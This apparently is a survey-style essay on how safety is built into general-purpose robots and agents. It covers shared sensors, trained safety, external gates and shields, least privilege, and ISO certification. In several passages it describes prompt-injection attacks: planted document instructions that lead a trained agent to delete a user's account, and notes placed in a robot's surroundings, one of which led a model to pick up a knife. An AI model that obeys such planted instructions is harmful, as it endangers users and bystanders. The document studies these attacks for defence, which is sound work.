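### When the policy and the filter share a camera

In Agarwal's trials on a physical arm, one external camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter. This setup is cheap and common, but one fault can make both fail. If glare hides a hand, the policy may move the arm towards it, and the filter has no constraint to stop the movement. A dirty lens, a frozen image, or a deliberately corrupted input can cause the same failure.

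Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous movement in 1% of encounters with a person, and the filter misses the person in 1%. If these errors are independent, a dangerous movement gets through in one encounter in 10,000. But if glare causes both errors in the same encounters, the filter stops none of these movements, and the rate rises to one in 100.

Independent sensing helps because a single fault or corrupted input is less likely to affect both systems. PaCo-VLA's force sensor registers contact even when the cameras show nothing, and its shield rejects force readings more than 0.05 seconds old. But force sensing cannot prevent the first touch, so a robot near people also needs a second way to detect them from a distance.

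The second sensor should fail for different reasons from the first. Two identical cameras side by side protect against a broken cable but not against glare. A camera and a laser scanner may both miss a glass door, which an ultrasonic sensor could detect from its echo. The filter also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. The safe choice is to treat the space as occupied if either sensor reports an obstacle, though this causes more false alarms and unnecessary stops.

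## Should safety be trained in, enforced outside, or both?

Robots need both safety training and outside enforcement because the two solve different problems. Training covers hazards that nobody has written down as rules, and it stops the policy from constantly proposing movements that a shield has to block. Enforcement outside the policy can come with a formal proof, and certification relies mostly on this enforcement. Few experiments measure how much each part contributes when a robot uses both.

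### The case for training

Many household hazards cannot be expressed as a formula. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*: a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and one that cleans a kitchen by mixing bleach with ammonia. They consider it infeasible to list a constraint for every such hazard. They also reject the idea that developers can build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards. They argue that safety should shape the data, architecture and training, with runtime guardrails as a final layer.

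Some of these hazards depend on what happened earlier. If a robot has loosened the lid of a jar, lifting the jar by its lid becomes dangerous, even though the distances in the scene haven't changed. A policy with memory could learn this, but a collision filter has no variable for whether the lid is loose.

In the SafeVLA paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that training can make a policy safer without making it less useful, and their simulated results support this. They also argue that a safety-trained policy fails more safely. With FLaRe, which was trained only for task success, runs with a higher safety cost were more likely to fail (the correlation between cost and success was −0.39). With SafeVLA the correlation was −0.18, which they treat as no correlation. But its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual 5% threshold, so a weaker link probably remains.

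*HazardArena* (2026) describes a simpler kind of training, which adds refusal examples to the demonstrations. The VLA model π0, fine-tuned only on safe tasks, completed 33% of unsafe tasks and 36% of safe ones. With refusal examples, its success on unsafe tasks fell to 4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. A second model, VLA-Adapter, fell from 22% to 1% on unsafe tasks, also with no loss on safe ones.

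### Rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a list of safety rules in ordinary language that developers put in a model's prompt. It leaves the weights unchanged but, like training, works only through the model's own judgement. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generate such rules automatically in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. One model adds a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, to an ordinary photograph, and another writes instructions that would cause harm in that scene and rules that would prevent it. People can then read the list, delete rules and add their own, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

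Sermanet and colleagues asked a model whether various instructions were undesirable and compared its answers with people's. The model agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the best one. The constitution helped more when the prompt also told the model to treat good as bad, with agreement at 80.9% with the constitution and 33.6% without it, though the two conditions used slightly different questions.

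Even at the best of these figures, about one answer in eight is wrong. Some errors came from reading a rule too literally. For example, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research, not for deployments that require safety guarantees.

A second model can also enforce the same rules from outside the policy. In one test, the team assumed that an attacker had already manipulated a driving model into issuing seven dangerous commands, such as hitting a pedestrian. A second model, with its own fixed prompt, checked each command against the camera images. The best versions caught all seven, including one with no constitution, so a separate check helped even without written rules. With only seven commands tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35%.

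### The case for enforcement outside the policy

Kim and colleagues' ICML 2026 position paper on modular guardrails divides robot safety into three kinds. Action safety covers physical constraints, such as avoiding collisions and staying within limits on joint angles and force. Decision safety is about whether an action suits its context, so it would rule out putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety is about whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. A robot that suddenly reaches past someone's face without touching them could meet the first two standards but fail the third.

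Some critics of relying on training argue mainly that it creates no boundary between the policy's decisions and the motors, so if a well-trained model fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing else stops the movement. They also think any single outside check is too narrow. A collision filter cannot recognize that handing over a knife is a bad idea, and a language model that can recognize this is too slow to prevent a collision.

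Kim and colleagues propose two gates. A decision gate screens plans and can require a new plan or request human input. An action gate then corrects or blocks individual commands just before they reach the motors.

The gates have to work together. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, leaving the robot frozen while holding the pan. In the paper's alternative, the monitoring software responds to the hazard by setting a minimum distance of 1 metre from the child, instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. The action gate enforces that distance while the robot slows down and moves the pan further away.

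This works because the software has translated a judgement about context into a distance, but someone or something still has to make that judgement. Sinha and colleagues point out that a guardrail for a general-purpose robot may need equally general knowledge of safety, which today means another learned model. For contextual hazards, outside enforcement therefore still relies on learned judgement, adding a second to the policy's own. The second judgement is valuable if its errors differ from the policy's, but Kim and colleagues concede that models from different companies may share training data and fail together.

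### Does the policy lack the information it needs?

A more radical argument says that no amount of training can make actions safe. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make it about software agents, which send messages, move money and delete files. A harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise one. Whether deleting an account is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the action is acceptable only if

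$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

Li and Zhao argue that $A$ does not appear in the text the model reads. The model also cannot reliably tell whether an instruction came from the user or from a document that someone else planted. They conclude that a separate program with a record of what the user granted should check every action and enforce least privilege, meaning the agent gets only the permissions its task requires.

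Their most striking evidence comes from a model that developers had trained to resist planted instructions. When a retrieved document included a request to demonstrate a deletion feature on a real user's account, the original model refused, but the trained model complied in 78% of such attacks because the request contained none of the words it had learned to associate with planted instructions.

Part of this argument carries over to robots. Sinha and colleagues note that switching off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. The switch looks the same at other times. If the policy's inputs are identical in both situations, it must give the action the same probability $q$ in both. It will wrongly cut the power with probability $q$ outside maintenance and fail to cut it with probability $1-q$ during maintenance, so no training can make both errors zero. Sermanet and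 colleagues describe a robot instructed to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. No constitution helps if nothing in the robot's inputs reveals the bomb.

But physical danger is often visible. A camera can show both the blade and the hand, which gives the policy much of the information it needs. SafeVLA and the refusal training in *HazardArena* both reduced harm without reducing task success. Even the source of an instruction can be visible. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) placed written instructions in robots' surroundings, such as a note asking for a power bank to be put in water. Across four of the six general-purpose models tested, only one attack succeeded, in which GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction on a tablet screen and picked up a knife. These models could presumably see that the words came from an object and not from the user.

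Missing information also limits an outside check, which can't detect the bomb either without a better sensor. And if a program can read the maintenance calendar, developers can also put the calendar in the policy's prompt. The outside check's remaining advantage is that it always applies the rule, whereas Logic-VLA received each safety rule as an input and still broke it in at least 18% of test flights. For robots, Li and Zhao's case for outside enforcement therefore seems right about permissions, but their claim that safety training is structurally incapable is too strong.

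Least privilege itself transfers well to robots. A robot clearing a table does not need permission to open the knife drawer, and a program can enforce that restriction without understanding the scene. It is harder to state what an open-ended request such as "tidy up" authorises, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem.

### Dividing the work

In a combined design, training determines how often the shield has to act. In the earlier knife example, preference alignment reduced the probability of an unsafe action from 0.02 to 0.00037 per decision. At 12,000 decisions an hour, a shield would have to block about 240 actions an hour before alignment and between four and five after it. With fewer corrections, the robot's tasks are interrupted less often, and the policy has to act less often from arm positions that were not in its training data.

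Safety training also limits the damage when one of the assumptions behind a proved shield fails. If the sensors miss a person, only the policy's trained behavior protects that person.

LEASH is a recent test of a combined design, although its planners are general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, that control the arm directly. Developers put a safety policy in the planner's prompt and give the same text to three gates. The gates review the task, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pouring movement during a longer skill. At each gate, a fast model uses the camera images to score the proposal's safety from 0 to 1, and the software allows the proposal only if the score is above a threshold. Each approval covers only the task or action under review, which applies the principle of least privilege.

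Each row of the table covers 276 simulated runs per condition. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Planner | Harm, planner alone | Harm, with LEASH | Safe success, planner alone | Safe success, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
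| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The combination clearly helps, and for Astra and Sol it added less than 2% to the running time. But the planners tested alone had neither the safety policy nor the gates, so the comparison does not show what each contributes. Zhu and colleagues considered the thousands of extra runs needed to separate them too expensive and examined the logs instead. In simulation, the first gate blocked about half of the unsafe tasks, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves.

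In the logs, more than 99.9% of the proposals the later gates approved for these two planners were safe. This is weak evidence that the gates work, because a careful planner makes few unsafe proposals. GPT-6 Luna made more of them, and the gates approved some. With a proved shield, the harm rate would not depend on the planner, so LEASH's gates are better described as good learned checkers than as a shield.

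On a real arm, four planners with LEASH caused no harm in 13 runs each, which is compatible with a harm rate of up to 21%. All four safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks, but none managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or hand someone a small knife. The robot often did not start these movements. Not moving is the right way to fail, but a kitchen or care robot would need to do such tasks.

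Nguyen and colleagues' test of their decoder comes closer to separating the effects of safety training and outside enforcement. The decoder's largest improvement was on an ordinary policy rather than a safety-trained one, as one would expect if safety training had already removed some of the errors the decoder corrects.

### A policy can come to depend on its filter

Carelessly combining trained-in safety with outside enforcement can make the policy worse. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated teams of robots by trial and error while a barrier filter corrected every unsafe command. A policy trained with a standard method collided in 98% of episodes once they removed the filter.

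If the policy commanded full speed towards an obstacle during training, the filter substituted a safe command and the robot did well, so training rewarded the unsafe command. Because the robots never came close to a collision, the policy also had no experience of recovering from a near-collision. A policy trained this way depends completely on the filter, and any fault in the filter is immediately dangerous.

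Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training so that the policy learns from the commands the robots executed rather than those it proposed, and also learns to imitate the filter's outputs in artificial situations where robots are about to collide. Without a filter, the new policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Versions that received the whole scene as input still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded scenes.

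The team also proves a bound for robots that can set their velocity directly. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy's command exceeds the approach speed that the barrier condition allows. If $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$ and the robot starts in the safe set, the margin $h$ always satisfies

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

Small errors therefore do not add up over time. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a 5-centimetre buffer around each obstacle, the policy could exceed the allowed approach speed by up to 10 centimetres per second at every step without colliding.

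This method comes closest to a guarantee from training alone, but training measures the average error over sampled situations, while the bound depends on the largest error the robot will ever make. The proof closes this gap by assuming that the sampled situations adequately cover those the robot will meet, and then bounds the probability of a collision at each step. The method also needs an explicit barrier function to imitate, so it cannot teach safety rules that lack one, such as rules about blueberries. The result applies to disc-shaped robots with known positions, and nobody has shown it for a VLA model.

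In their position paper, Kim and colleagues recommend a similar exchange in which the policy learns to avoid proposals that the gates would reject. The gates would stay in place after training, so the policy's remaining errors would matter less.

### What certification asks

*From bits to atoms* (2026) describes three coexisting traditions in robot safety. Functional safety began with industrial robots and deals with component failures. Physical safety came with robots that share a workspace with people, and it limits force and pressure. Behavioural safety, the newest, deals with bad decisions in unpredictable surroundings through methods such as value alignment and runtime monitoring. Certification is most developed for the first two.

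A safety function is a specific protective action, such as stopping the arm when a scanner detects someone within a set distance. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, engineers give each function a performance level from a to e, according to how often it may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Average time between them, at least |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
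| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

For a simple function, engineers can estimate the rate from its parts. Suppose that, per ten million hours, the scanner fails dangerously twice, the control unit once and the brakes three times. The total of six is within level d. Now suppose the function also relies on a neural network that fails to detect a person once in 1,000 hours. The total is then about one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, which is too many even for level a.

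The calculation is also meant for parts that break at random, and networks don't fail that way. A network that misses a crouching child in one image will miss the child every time it gets that image, in every robot with the same weights. Developers could try to establish the failure rate by testing, but demonstrating level d would take about three million hours (342 years of robot time) without a dangerous failure.

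Manufacturers usually certify safety functions separately from the learned policy. They can then retrain the policy without repeating the certification, as long as the policy cannot interfere with the safety function. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that emergency stops and interlocks keep working even if the model or the network connection fails.

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep learning out of safety functions. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes requirements for robots that work alongside people, but it is a standard for industrial robots and does not set requirements for household robots.

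A high performance level does not make a robot safe in every sense. A stop function at level d will almost always work when the scanner detects someone, but it will not prevent the robot from handing a baby a blueberry, which is a choking hazard. Learned models might one day handle such hazards in a certified system. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) names ISO 13849-1 and the related standard IEC 61508 as goals for the models it tests. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model in those tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Newer models do better, but *ARC* points out that good benchmark results would still not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

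### How developers describe their own safety layers

Google DeepMind uses a layered design. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting, with separate low-level systems for hazards such as collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the semantic, physical and operational layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. However, layers that rely on the same camera may miss the same hazards.

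Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that its newer planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect people nearby and call a safety tool that stops the robot if someone comes too close. The company calls this a key requirement of the standards for robots that work with people. A stop that depends on a learned model noticing the person is a useful extra layer, but by the reasoning behind performance levels, it should not replace a certified scanner. Google DeepMind describes a similar feature of the earlier 1.5 model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

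Some companies provide only the policy. Zhu and colleagues tested two online services, the Dream API and PokeBot's RoboAPI, which take in a robot's observations and return actions. In an adapted simulation, the Dream API caused no harm but completed only 28% of runs safely, while RoboAPI caused harm in 59% of runs and completed none safely. The team could not test LEASH with either service because it could not modify the software around the policy. Customers of such services have to supply the outer layers themselves. Google DeepMind likewise tells people who want to test its models that they are responsible for using the models and any equipment safely.
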